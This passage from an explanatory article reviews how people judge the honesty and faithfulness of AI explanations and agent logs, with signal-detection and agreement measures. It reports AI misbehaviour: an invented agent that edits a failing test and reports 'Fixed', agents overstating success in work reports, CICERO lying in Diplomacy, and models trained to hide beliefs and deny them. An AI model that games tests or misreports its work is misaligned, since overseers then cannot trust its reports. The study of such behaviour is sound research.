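# How people judge the plausibility and honesty of short AI explanations and agent logs

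## What raters see and what they are asked to judge

Large language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt, usually explain their work. A chatbot gives an answer and a few sentences of justification. An agent, which is a model connected to tools to search the web, edit files or run programs, finishes a task and writes a message about what it did. People read these accounts to decide whether the work is right, whether the account is honest and what the system was trying to do. A rater is anyone who reads a system's output and judges it, whether or not they are paid to.

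### The records and who writes them

A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes before its final answer, often at length and with false starts. A *summary* is a shorter version of the trace, which a second model may write. A *rationale* is a short justification the model gives after its answer. A *self-report* is an agent's closing message about what it did and what resulted. A *log* is a list of the agent's actions, such as opening a file or running a command, that the software around the agent records.

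The log differs from the other material raters see because the agent does not compose it. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) base their study of developers' sessions with coding agents on this difference. They treat the plan an agent states beforehand and the report it writes afterwards as narration, and check both against the log. They also point out that the situation is new, because research on trust in automation assumed that a designer had chosen what the operator would see, such as a display of the machine's confidence, whereas an agent's account and behaviour come from the same process.

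Logs have the opposite drawback of being long. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed SWE-chat, an existing public collection of recorded sessions. The 5,475 sessions with at least one action averaged about 65 actions each. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, went through 96 logs from web-browsing agents by hand, which took about 20 hours. The average log had about twelve steps, and a reader needed about three of them to check the answer. The rest were homepage loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks. Many web agents also link to the pages they visited, but a link may open the page without the filters or sorting the agent had applied, so the reader has to rebuild the search.

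Few users of the leading commercial models see a raw reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return no reasoning text by default, though developers can request a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and provides a summary only on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, its models return the final output by default, a summary on request, and the reasoning state only in encrypted form.

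These are defaults for developers, who then decide what their own users see. Inconsistent labels could also easily lead a rater to mistake a summary for the full thinking process. Google's Agent Studio, a console for building with its Gemini models, shows summaries by default, but Google Cloud's *Thinking* page describes these summaries as "the full thinking process" near the top and only calls them summaries further down.

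Some models that anyone can download and run provide raw traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host its open gpt-oss models should return the raw text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used real traces from the open model DeepSeek R1 and summaries written by GPT-4o-mini. People's judgments of raw traces may not apply to the tidier text that most users get.

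### Who the raters are and what depends on them

AI companies pay people to compare and score answers, then use those judgments to train models to produce more of what raters approved. If raters approve explanations that merely sound right, training will push the model towards giving more of them.

Most raters are users deciding whether to accept a piece of work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a developer who delegates a task, steps away, comes back to a message, perhaps glances at the changed lines and moves on. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone who asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and gets back a street address. That person cannot tell from the address whether the agent applied the student filter.

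Investigators usually read an agent's logs after a failure. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build multi-agent systems, describes logs as the way to reconstruct why something went wrong, and one participant said developers tend to start thinking about transparency at that point. Logs are the fullest record of an agent's work, so that record is read most carefully after a visible failure, and may never be read that carefully when the work looks fine. Safety researchers read the same kinds of material to decide whether a model deceived someone or broke its instructions, and their findings can affect whether a company releases the model.

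### Five questions that are easy to run together

A verdict such as "this looks good" can mean any of several things. It helps to separate five questions:

- *Is the account plausible?* Plausibility is how convincing an account seems to a reader.
- *Is the answer correct?* For an agent, this means whether the work does what the person needed.
- *Is the account faithful?* Faithfulness is how well an account matches the process that produced the answer or action.
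- *Is the account honest?* Honesty is saying what one takes to be true, without trying to mislead. A false statement can be honest.
- *What was the system trying to do?*

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the standard argument for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons the model never used.

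They also make the more provocative claim that people cannot judge faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. Ratings of how good an explanation is therefore measure plausibility, even if the questionnaire calls it something else.

An explanation can help people make decisions even if it is false as a description of the model, so measuring its usefulness does not show whether it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose a system highlights words presented as the reasons for its answer, but it actually picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted content words more and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

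The claim seems right about what goes on inside a model but too strong about what an agent does. If an agent reports that it ran the tests, a rater with the log can check whether it did. The argument still applies in full to why the agent ran them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and a critic can always find an input for which it departs from the model's actual reasoning. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. This question remains hard to answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

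Any two of the five questions can have different answers. Most of the cases below are invented.

| Questions | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Plausible, correct | A model writes a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Palod and colleagues showed participants arguments of this kind. |
| Plausible, faithful | The judge reads that prior convictions drove the prediction. The model relied on the defendant's postcode. |
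| Plausible, honest | A chatbot admits that it guessed. The admission is honest and convinces nobody. |
| Plausible, aim | An agent clears disk space as asked, but describes it so clumsily that the reader suspects sabotage. |
| Correct, faithful | A model adds up the wrong column and accurately describes adding up that column. The account is faithful and the total is wrong. |
| Correct, honest | A model gives last year's tax rate and takes it to be current. |
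| Correct, aim | An agent tries to book the day the user wanted, misreads the date format and books another. |
| Faithful, honest | A model cites a rule of grammar and takes that to be its reason, while a hint in the prompt settled the answer. The rationale is honest and unfaithful. |
| Faithful, aim | An agent accurately reports copying files to an outside server. The report fits a backup and a theft equally well. |
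| Honest, aim | An agent openly reports that it switched off a safety check to finish sooner. |

The honest but unfaithful rationale is probably the least intuitive of these. People do something similar when they give a sincere but mistaken reason for a choice. A rater who catches such a rationale knows the account is false but would need more evidence to call it a lie.

### Lying, deception and whether a model believes anything

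Honesty and aim are harder to define than the other three, because both seem to require that the system believes or wants something. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the traditional definition of lying as saying something you believe to be false, with the intention that the listener believe it. The philosopher Roy Sorensen drops the intention and counts any assertion of something you don't believe as a lie. Deception is broader than lying, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that you can deceive without saying anything false, by a feint or by leaving something out. For example, AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, learned to feint by sending troops to one place to distract from an attack elsewhere.

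Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs at all. Functionalists hold that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief in a system's behaviour, so if talk of beliefs and goals explains what a model does, that is good evidence that it has them. Representationalists also require internal states that carry content and cause behaviour in the right way. Murray Shanahan and colleagues think of a language model as playing roles that the prompt sets up. Emily Bender and colleagues deny that language models understand anything and call them "stochastic parrots". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a functional view of belief but still concludes that models' beliefs are unstable and depend on context far more than those of people or animals.

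Park and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining deception without reference to the system's own beliefs, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their best-known example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. After its servers went down for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The traditional definition would require showing that CICERO believed this was false, whereas Park and colleagues can point to a pattern of misleading messages that helped it win. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), uses a similar definition but adds that the false belief must lead the person to act in a way that benefits the system.

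Another way is to keep the word "belief" and test for it through behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a version by Francis Ward and colleagues, in which an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it observes the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. An experimenter can check this by changing the inputs. If the agent behaves the same either way, the experimenter can't tell from its behaviour whether it believes the claim.

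*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition of deception from psychology, keeping two requirements that some other definitions drop, a deliberate attempt to deceive and a belief "that the LLM itself considers false". Suppose a chatbot has learned to please and praises every essay it sees. Park and colleagues count this as deception, but under the psychological definition it depends on whether the chatbot considers the essay bad.

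The behavioural definitions are easier to test, but they are not much help to a rater who has only one report and one log. Park's requires a pattern over many cases, and Ward's requires a second run with different inputs. Without either, a verdict of "dishonest" has to go beyond what the report and log show.

### An invented example: the edited test

Suppose a shop's software has a function that works out the delivery charge. An automated test, a small program that runs the function and compares the result with an expected value, is failing: the function returns 12 and the test expects 10. A developer asks an agent to repair the failing code. The log has four entries:

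1. Read `delivery.py` (the code).
2. Read `test_delivery.py` (the test).
3. Edit `test_delivery.py`: replace the expected value 10 with 12.
4. Run the tests: all pass.

The agent then reports: "Fixed. All tests pass."

The report is *plausible* because an agent that had really repaired the code could have written the same words. A developer who reads only the report has no reason to doubt it, but the third entry in the log provides one.

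Whether the work is *correct* depends on the price list, which is in neither the report nor the log. If delivery costs 10, the function still overcharges every customer, and the developer has also lost the test that would have caught it. If the shop had raised the charge to 12 and nobody had updated the test, the agent was right to change the test, although the developer had asked for something else.

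The report is partly *faithful*. "All tests pass" matches the fourth log entry, but "Fixed" leaves out the third, the edit to the test, which is the action the developer most needs to know about. Neither the report nor the log includes the agent's reason for that edit. A reasoning trace might, if the developer could get one, though a trace can be unfaithful too.

Whether the report is honest depends on what the agent believed and why it wrote "Fixed". If it believed the test was out of date, "Fixed" is honest but careless. If it believed the code was faulty and wrote "Fixed" to make the developer think the code was repaired, it lied in the traditional sense. If it had written only "All tests pass" for the same purpose, it would have deceived the developer without saying anything false. To apply Ward's test, one could run the agent twice more, once with a price list in the folder that gives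 the charge as 10 and once with a list that gives it as 12. If the agent edits the test both times, it is not responding to the price, and its behaviour reveals no belief about the price. To apply Park's definition, one would look at many sessions to see whether the agent regularly reports repairs it has not made, and what outcome that serves.

The log's four entries don't show what the agent was trying to do. It may have been correcting an outdated test, taking the shortest route to a passing result, or following a request it had misread. All three would leave the same entries. A rater who picks one is relying on something outside the log, such as how these agents usually behave or what the same actions would mean from a colleague.

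## How raters' accuracy and bias are measured

The obvious way to test raters is to show them a mix of honest and dishonest reports and count how many they judge correctly. That count hides a lot. Suppose half the reports are dishonest, and three invented raters each get 60% right:

- Ana accepts 80% of the honest reports and 60% of the dishonest ones.
- Ben accepts 40% of the honest reports and 20% of the dishonest ones.
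- Cleo accepts 99% of the honest reports and 79% of the dishonest ones.

Ana misses most of the lies. Ben catches most of them but also calls most of the honest reports dishonest. Cleo misses even more lies than Ana, but when she calls a report dishonest, she is right about 95% of the time. The 60% figure would not help a company choose one of them to check its models.

Percentage correct reflects both a rater's *response bias* and their *sensitivity*. Response bias is a general leaning towards one verdict, whatever the case. Sensitivity is how well the rater tells good cases from bad ones, apart from that leaning. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) illustrates why the two should be separated. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their response bias changes. Remedies designed for that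 change would fail if the real cause were declining sensitivity. Similarly, raters who can't tell honest AI reports from dishonest ones need better evidence, such as the log, while raters who can tell them apart but hesitate to accuse may only need different instructions.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two with a little arithmetic. It needs two rates:

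- H, the hit rate, is the share of honest items that the rater judges honest.
- F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of dishonest items that the rater judges honest.

A lie that a rater believes is called a "false alarm" because "honest" is treated as the "yes" answer. F counts these mistaken "yes" answers.

The theory assumes that each report gives the rater an impression of honesty, which varies in strength. Honest reports make a stronger impression on average, but some dishonest reports make a stronger impression than some honest ones. The rater has a cut-off, the *criterion*, and says "honest" whenever the impression exceeds it. If the impressions from the two kinds of report follow bell curves of the same width, H and F are enough to calculate how far apart the curves are and where the cut-off is.

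The conversion uses a function called z, which any spreadsheet can compute. z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For Ana, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.60) is 0.25. Her d′ is therefore about 0.59 and her c about −0.55.

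A d′ of 0 means a rater cannot tell honest reports from dishonest ones. Ana's d′ of 0.59 means the peaks of the two curves are only 0.59 standard deviations apart, so the curves overlap heavily. A c of 0 puts the cut-off midway between the peaks, and a negative c means the rater leans towards answering "honest". Ana's cut-off falls below the average dishonest report, so she accepts more than half of the dishonest reports.

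Ben's d′ is also 0.59, so he tells the reports apart as well as Ana does, but his c is +0.55, so he leans just as far in the opposite direction. Cleo tells them apart far better, with a d′ of 1.52, but she leans so strongly towards "honest" (c is −1.57) that her percentage correct is no higher than theirs.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, and people who knew more about the task shifted just as much.

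If the assumption of equal widths is false, d′ changes with the rater's leaning, and yes-or-no verdicts are not enough to detect the problem. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend asking for graded ratings instead, say from 1 to 6. Each boundary between neighbouring ratings then acts as a separate cut-off with its own H and F. Plotting H against F for all the cut-offs gives a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

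Perfect scores are also a problem because z(1) is infinite. The usual fix adds half an item to the count of "honest" verdicts and a whole item to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. A near-perfect rater's d′ then depends on the length of the test. If a rater accepts every honest report and half of the dishonest ones, d′ is about 2.0 with 20 reports of each kind and 2.8 with 200.

A "not sure" option can also distort these measures. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, offered that option and left those answers out of d′ and c. Leaving them out is reasonable, but a rater who gives a verdict only in easy cases will then get a higher d′ than an equally skilled rater who always gives one.

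The sign of c depends on which answer counts as "yes". Ana's negative c means trust, but it would mean suspicion in a study where "reject this work" is the yes answer. Comparing c across two papers therefore requires first checking which answer each one counts as "yes".

### When dishonesty is rare

Tests often make half the items dishonest, but in ordinary use the share may be much lower. Suppose 5% of reports are dishonest and Ana reads 1,000 of them. She accepts 760 of the 950 honest reports and 30 of the 50 dishonest ones. She is now right 78% of the time, although her skill has not changed. She also calls 210 reports dishonest, but only 20 of them (about 9.5%) are.

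In general, if p is the share of reports that are dishonest, then:

share of accusations that are right = p(1 − F) / [p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − H)]

| Rater | d′ | c | Correct when 50% are dishonest | Correct when 5% are dishonest | Accusations that are right when 5% are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.59 | −0.55 | 60% | 78% | 9.5% |
| Ben | 0.59 | +0.55 | 60% | 42% | 6.6% |
| Cleo | 1.52 | −1.57 | 60% | 95% | 52.5% |

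Someone who called every report honest without reading it would score 95%, as high as Cleo. Many studies avoid this problem by reporting *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of honest items and the share of dishonest items that the rater gets right. All three raters have a balanced accuracy of 60% whatever the base rate, so this measure can't distinguish them.

Half of Ana's accusations would be right if she caught as many lies but wrongly accused only about 2% of honest reports, instead of 20%. The same arithmetic applies to AI judges. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 look for several kinds of manipulation in chatbot answers. One kind was excessive caution that shuts down legitimate questions. GPT-4.1 caught 99% of these cases, and 82% of its alarms were right when half the answers contained the behaviour. By the formula above, that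 share would fall to about 19% if 5% of answers contained it, and to about 4% if 1% did.

Base rates also affect what counts as a bias. If nearly all reports are honest, leaning towards "honest" is sensible. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar point using a model of people who get advice from an AI system. Leaning neither way works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Leaning towards accepting the advice helps when the AI is more accurate and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

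*Truth bias* is the tendency to judge statements honest more often than the evidence warrants. A negative c in an experiment suggests truth bias but doesn't prove it. Participants may expect most statements to be honest because most of what they read in daily life is, and they may not have been told that half of the test items are lies.

### Agreement between raters

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, and researchers report how often two raters agree. Raw agreement can be high for a dull reason: two people who call nearly everything honest will agree on nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce given how often each rater uses each verdict, pₑ:

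κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how little of an agent's work its closing report mentions. To do this, they needed to know whether the log supported each claim in a report. Simple matching rules settled many claims, and a language model judged the rest. To check the model, they judged 99 of those remaining claims by hand without looking at its verdicts.

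| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By hand: supported** | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| **By hand: unsupported** | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| **Total** | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The two sets of verdicts agree on 29 + 26 = 55 of the 99 claims, so pₒ is 0.56. The hand verdict was "supported" for 36 claims, and the model's was "supported" for 66. If the two sets were independent, both verdicts would be "supported" for (36/99) × (66/99), or 24% of claims, and both would be "unsupported" for (63/99) × (33/99), or 21%. That makes pₑ about 0.45, so chance alone would produce most of the raw agreement. Kappa is (0.56 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.19 when calculated from the unrounded values.

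Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.26 for this kappa. That looks too narrow for 99 claims, and the standard formula gives roughly 0.03 to 0.34. Agreement is poor under either interval.

The disagreements also lean one way, with the model crediting the agent in 37 cases where the hand coding did not and the reverse happening only 7 times. If the hand coding is right, the model has an H of 0.81 and an F of 0.59, almost the same as Ana's. These rates are rough because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich chose the sample partly by the model's verdicts. They responded sensibly to the disagreements by drawing no conclusions from the one measure that depended on whether the model judged claims to be supported.

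Kappa can fall while raw agreement rises. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), crowd workers read conversations between AI agents. When they judged whether each of four kinds of influence was present, pairs of workers agreed 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. When they judged whether an automatic scorer had labelled a passage correctly, agreement rose to 76% but kappa fell to 0.14. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement on the first task and 72% on the second.

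Raters also agree less when the choices are finer. Three annotators in *DelegationBench* (2026) judged 156 situations in which an AI agent could act, ask first, request something or refuse. Pairs of annotators agreed on the exact option in 63% to 69% of cases, and on whether the agent should simply act in 74% to 80%. People may likewise agree that a report has a problem but disagree on whether it is wrong, unfaithful or dishonest.

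Even very high agreement does not show that raters are right. If Ana and a colleague both judged reports only by whether each one mentions tests, they would agree every time, for a kappa of 1, but could still be right only 60% of the time. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) found a similar pattern when they asked participants which step in a reasoning trace had mattered. On questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer out of four, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

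Detailed rules can raise agreement a good deal. In *DECOR* (2026), two specialists used a strict protocol to label deception in 600 scenarios and reached a kappa of 0.87 for the model's reasoning and 0.84 for its responses. This is good evidence that two trained people can apply the protocol consistently, but they could do so even if its definition of deception were wrong.

### Confidence and calibration

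Raters can also say how sure they are. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a rater is and how often the rater is right. Suppose Ana gives ten verdicts at 90% confidence and ten at 60%. She gets seven of the 90% verdicts right and six of the 60% verdicts right. She is overconfident at 90% and well calibrated at 60%.

A common summary is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a rater's confidence and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Ana's score of 0.245 is barely better than the 0.25 she would get by saying "50% sure" every time. If she had said 70% where she said 90%, she would have scored 0.225 with the same verdicts.

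Good calibration doesn't require much skill. A rater who is right 60% of the time and always says "60% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use that confidence to tell which verdicts need a second look.

Raw confidence ratings are also hard to compare between people. One *DelegationBench* annotator rated their confidence 5 on 155 of the 156 situations, while another averaged 3.3. The study did not pool or compare their ratings.

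In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used 40% of their test items to fit a curve that converted people's stated confidence into the accuracy they had actually achieved, then tested the result on the other 60%. They did the same for an AI model, and used either the person's answer or the AI's depending on confidence. This raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong, which recalibration can't fix.

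### How test items get a known answer

H, F and calibration all need items with a known answer, and someone has to establish it.

The simplest method is to plant errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. One version of the assistant's answer recommends a restaurant that meets all three conditions, and the other recommends one that is too expensive. The evidence always includes a review complaining about the price, so a careful rater can catch the error.

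Planting errors lets researchers measure clearly how well raters detect those kinds of errors. Chen and colleagues point out that their planted errors were always visible, so their results do not show how well raters detect concealed ones. Errors that a model makes by itself may also look quite different from planted ones.

Easy errors can also cause a measurement problem. The five AI models used as raters in this study caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors. As the assistant's account of its checking grew more detailed, one model's rejection rate for correct answers rose from 58% to 96%. Chen and colleagues describe the general pattern as a shift in the criterion (c). That seems right but incomplete, because a rater who rejects almost everything is also worse at telling right from wrong. With catch rates already near 100%, it is hard to tell how much of the change is in c and how much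 is in sensitivity (d′).

Faithfulness has to be measured another way, because nobody can plant a model's reasons. Levy and colleagues deleted a sentence from a reasoning trace, kept everything else, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced it. They turned off the randomness in the model's output so that only the deletion could change the result. A second model scored the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. They counted scores of 2 or less as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change, and left out everything in between.

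This does test cause and effect, but only narrowly. If a trace makes the same point twice, deleting either sentence may change nothing even though the model used the point. After a deletion, the model is also continuing a text that it did not write in that form. The result shows only how one sentence affects another, which is not enough to explain why the model gave its final answer.

Raters' accuracy in judging honesty is even harder to measure, because the researcher needs a model that says one thing and believes another. Training a model to say that the sky is green isn't enough, because the model may come to believe it or may produce the words by reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked at seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

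They therefore trained 13 new models. For each, they wrote instructions describing a secret, such as believing that the user is a woman but denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They ran an ordinary model under those instructions, had another model make small corrections to the transcripts, and trained the ordinary model on the corrected transcripts without the instructions. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, one of the finished models reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine endings. When asked directly for the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny knowing, and then does so.

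Cooney and colleagues checked for the belief in two ways. They discarded responses whose reasoning trace showed no clear sign of it, and they set new tasks where it was relevant but not mentioned. On these tasks, the gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because it could often answer acceptably without using it.

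This is probably the best available source of known lies, but the labels are still uncertain. The training included reasoning traces, so a model may have learned from them to mention the secret in its own traces. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also circular, because proving the hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. The test therefore includes only lies that can be detected in some way. An AI judge that read the reasoning traces reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, while the other detectors ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Part of the judge's lead comes from selecting lies that are readable in the trace. Cooney and colleagues add that some labels may be wrong, so a perfect detector might score below 100%.

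### Why honesty and intent are harder to establish than correctness

A price list can settle whether a delivery charge is correct, but no such document exists for what a model believed or wanted.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* illustrates this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, an agent that writes "Fixed" after every task may be trying to deceive the user, or it may just have learned to write that.

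Role-play is another problem. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and steady gaze. Under the test's rules, this is dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But the reply reads more like fiction, and the model may have treated the whole exchange as fiction.

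A prompt can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, and concluded that it was probably sincere. Its claim to be Qwen would still be labeled a lie if the label were based on what Gemini says about itself in other conversations.

Researchers can score raters against labels based on the reasoning trace, labeling a response deceptive if the trace states a plan to deceive. This works well when the model writes its plan down, but any deceptive response whose plan is unwritten gets mislabeled as honest.

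One shortcut for labelling intent is to give the model the aim. Srivastav and colleagues labelled an answer as manipulative if their software had triggered instructions to manipulate, and people checked a tenth of the data. The label is a fairly reliable record of what the answer contains, but weaker evidence that the model had an aim, since it may only have been following instructions.

Errors in the labels cause errors in the scores. If a tenth of the items labelled dishonest are really honest, a rater who makes no mistakes will accept that tenth and get an F of 0.10, as if they had missed one lie in ten.

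## What explanations and logs leave out

A developer who reads only an agent's closing message sees a small part of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how small that part is, using all 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and their 355,942 logged actions.

### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared each session's plan, log and report. They had a language model split the plan into steps and the report into claims, then classified the contents of all three records into six action types: reading, writing, executing (running commands or tests), using the network, orchestrating (managing task lists or other agents) and other.

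Suppose the agent in the delivery-charge example plans to read the code, correct it and run the tests. It reads the code and the test, edits the code, and stops without running the tests. It then reports, "Fixed. All tests pass."

| Record | Action types |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write |
| Report | write ("Fixed"), execute ("All tests pass") |

*Omission* is the share of log entries that no claim in the report refers to:

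omission = 1 − (log entries that a claim refers to) / (all log entries)

"Fixed" refers to the edit, but no log entry matches "All tests pass". The report covers one of the three log entries, so the omission rate is 0.67.

The other two measures use LCS(A, B), the length of the longest series of action types that occurs in the same order in both A and B, with gaps allowed. *Divergence* is how far the agent departed from its plan:

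divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (steps in the plan)

The plan and the log share "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. *Repair* is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / (claims in the report)

Both claims fit the plan and only one fits the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5.

The six action types don't distinguish editing a test from editing the code, because both count as writing. In the original version of the example, the agent edited the test instead of the code and then ran the tests. With the same plan, divergence would be 0.

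### One action in eleven

Average omission was 0.906, so a typical report referred to about one action in eleven. Most of this omission follows from the lengths of the sessions and reports. The scoring credits each claim with at most one action, so "I updated all twelve handlers" would get credit for one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, which can cover at most 7% of those actions.

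Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a language model could recover from the report alone. The model listed the actions the report implied, and its score was twice the number of matching actions divided by the combined length of its list and the log. The average score was 0.20. This measure has the same problem, because a model that lists only four actions from a log of 59, all correctly, scores 8/63, or about 0.13, which is close to the median of 0.14.

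Neither figure is evidence of concealment, because few developers want to hear about every file an agent opened, and a good summary could score as badly as one that hides the awkward parts. The paper's abstract also describes both figures as unrelated to whether the session later needed human correction. In the results, however, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines, but that difference is too small to help a rater.

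Repair, which measures how much more a report resembles the plan than the log, had a median of zero and was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report. On the fitted line, however, repair was 0.77 higher when an agent followed none of its plan than when it followed all of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports move back towards the plan as the agent departs from it.

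Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. Repair can be positive only in sessions that depart from the plan, because when the agent carries out its whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan also occurs in the log. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed the slope, but it doesn't remove this constraint. The drift is probably still real to some extent, since reports in the most divergent sessions tended to resemble the plan more, which the formulas allow but don't guarantee. An agent that writes its summary by going back over its plan would produce the same pattern without any intent to mislead.

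The share of claims the log doesn't support came out at 35.3%, but this measure failed validation because it depended on model verdicts that disagreed with the hand coding of 99 claims. The omission measure also relies partly on that model, which matched some claims to actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that the model's leniency could only make omission look lower than it is.

### What a reader can learn from a report

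Checking whether a reader can answer questions about the work from a report is a better test than counting the actions it mentions, because a good summary can leave out many actions. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents work on 37 tasks and used a model to write 4,799 questions about what happened, including failures, decisions and remaining risks. Another model answered 52.0% correctly from the agents' reports, 73.6% from everything that appeared in the terminal and 92.7% from the full record.

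In one task, the agent noticed that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out, but its reports never conveyed this. Agents answered 93.6% of direct questions correctly, so a developer who asked about the problem would probably have learned of it, but the reports gave developers no reason to ask.

Some of this loss comes from ordinary summarising. To see how much, Xu and colleagues had two models pick the questions that mattered for supervising the work. On the questions both models picked, the gap between the report and the full record was 36 points, not much below the 41 points across all questions. Rewriting the reports at the same length, with access to the full record, raised the score by about eight points. So agents could have used the space better, but including most of the missing information would probably have required longer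 reports.

Two people examined a sample of the lost facts and judged that more than half concerned something the report had mentioned without enough detail, so a check for omitted topics would miss them. For example, one report mentioned a test but didn't identify the two scripts involved or explain what each did. Adding another bare mention of such facts didn't help the reader, but adding evidence from the record raised the score 19 points above what the bare mention achieved.

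Reports can also be wrong about what they do include. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 SWE-chat reports against the records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. One author annotated the reports and another verified the annotations, so the two didn't rate the reports independently. The share of reports containing a false claim may be lower than 37%, since an unsupported claim can be true.

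Yang and colleagues separately studied claims that agents took back after users challenged them. Of the 339 they could classify, 69% overstated success. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded every database command. A rater who checked only whether the log contained the edit would have accepted the report.

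### Testing explanations with planted hints

A log doesn't show why a model chose answer B. Researchers get around this by planting a possible reason themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to B.
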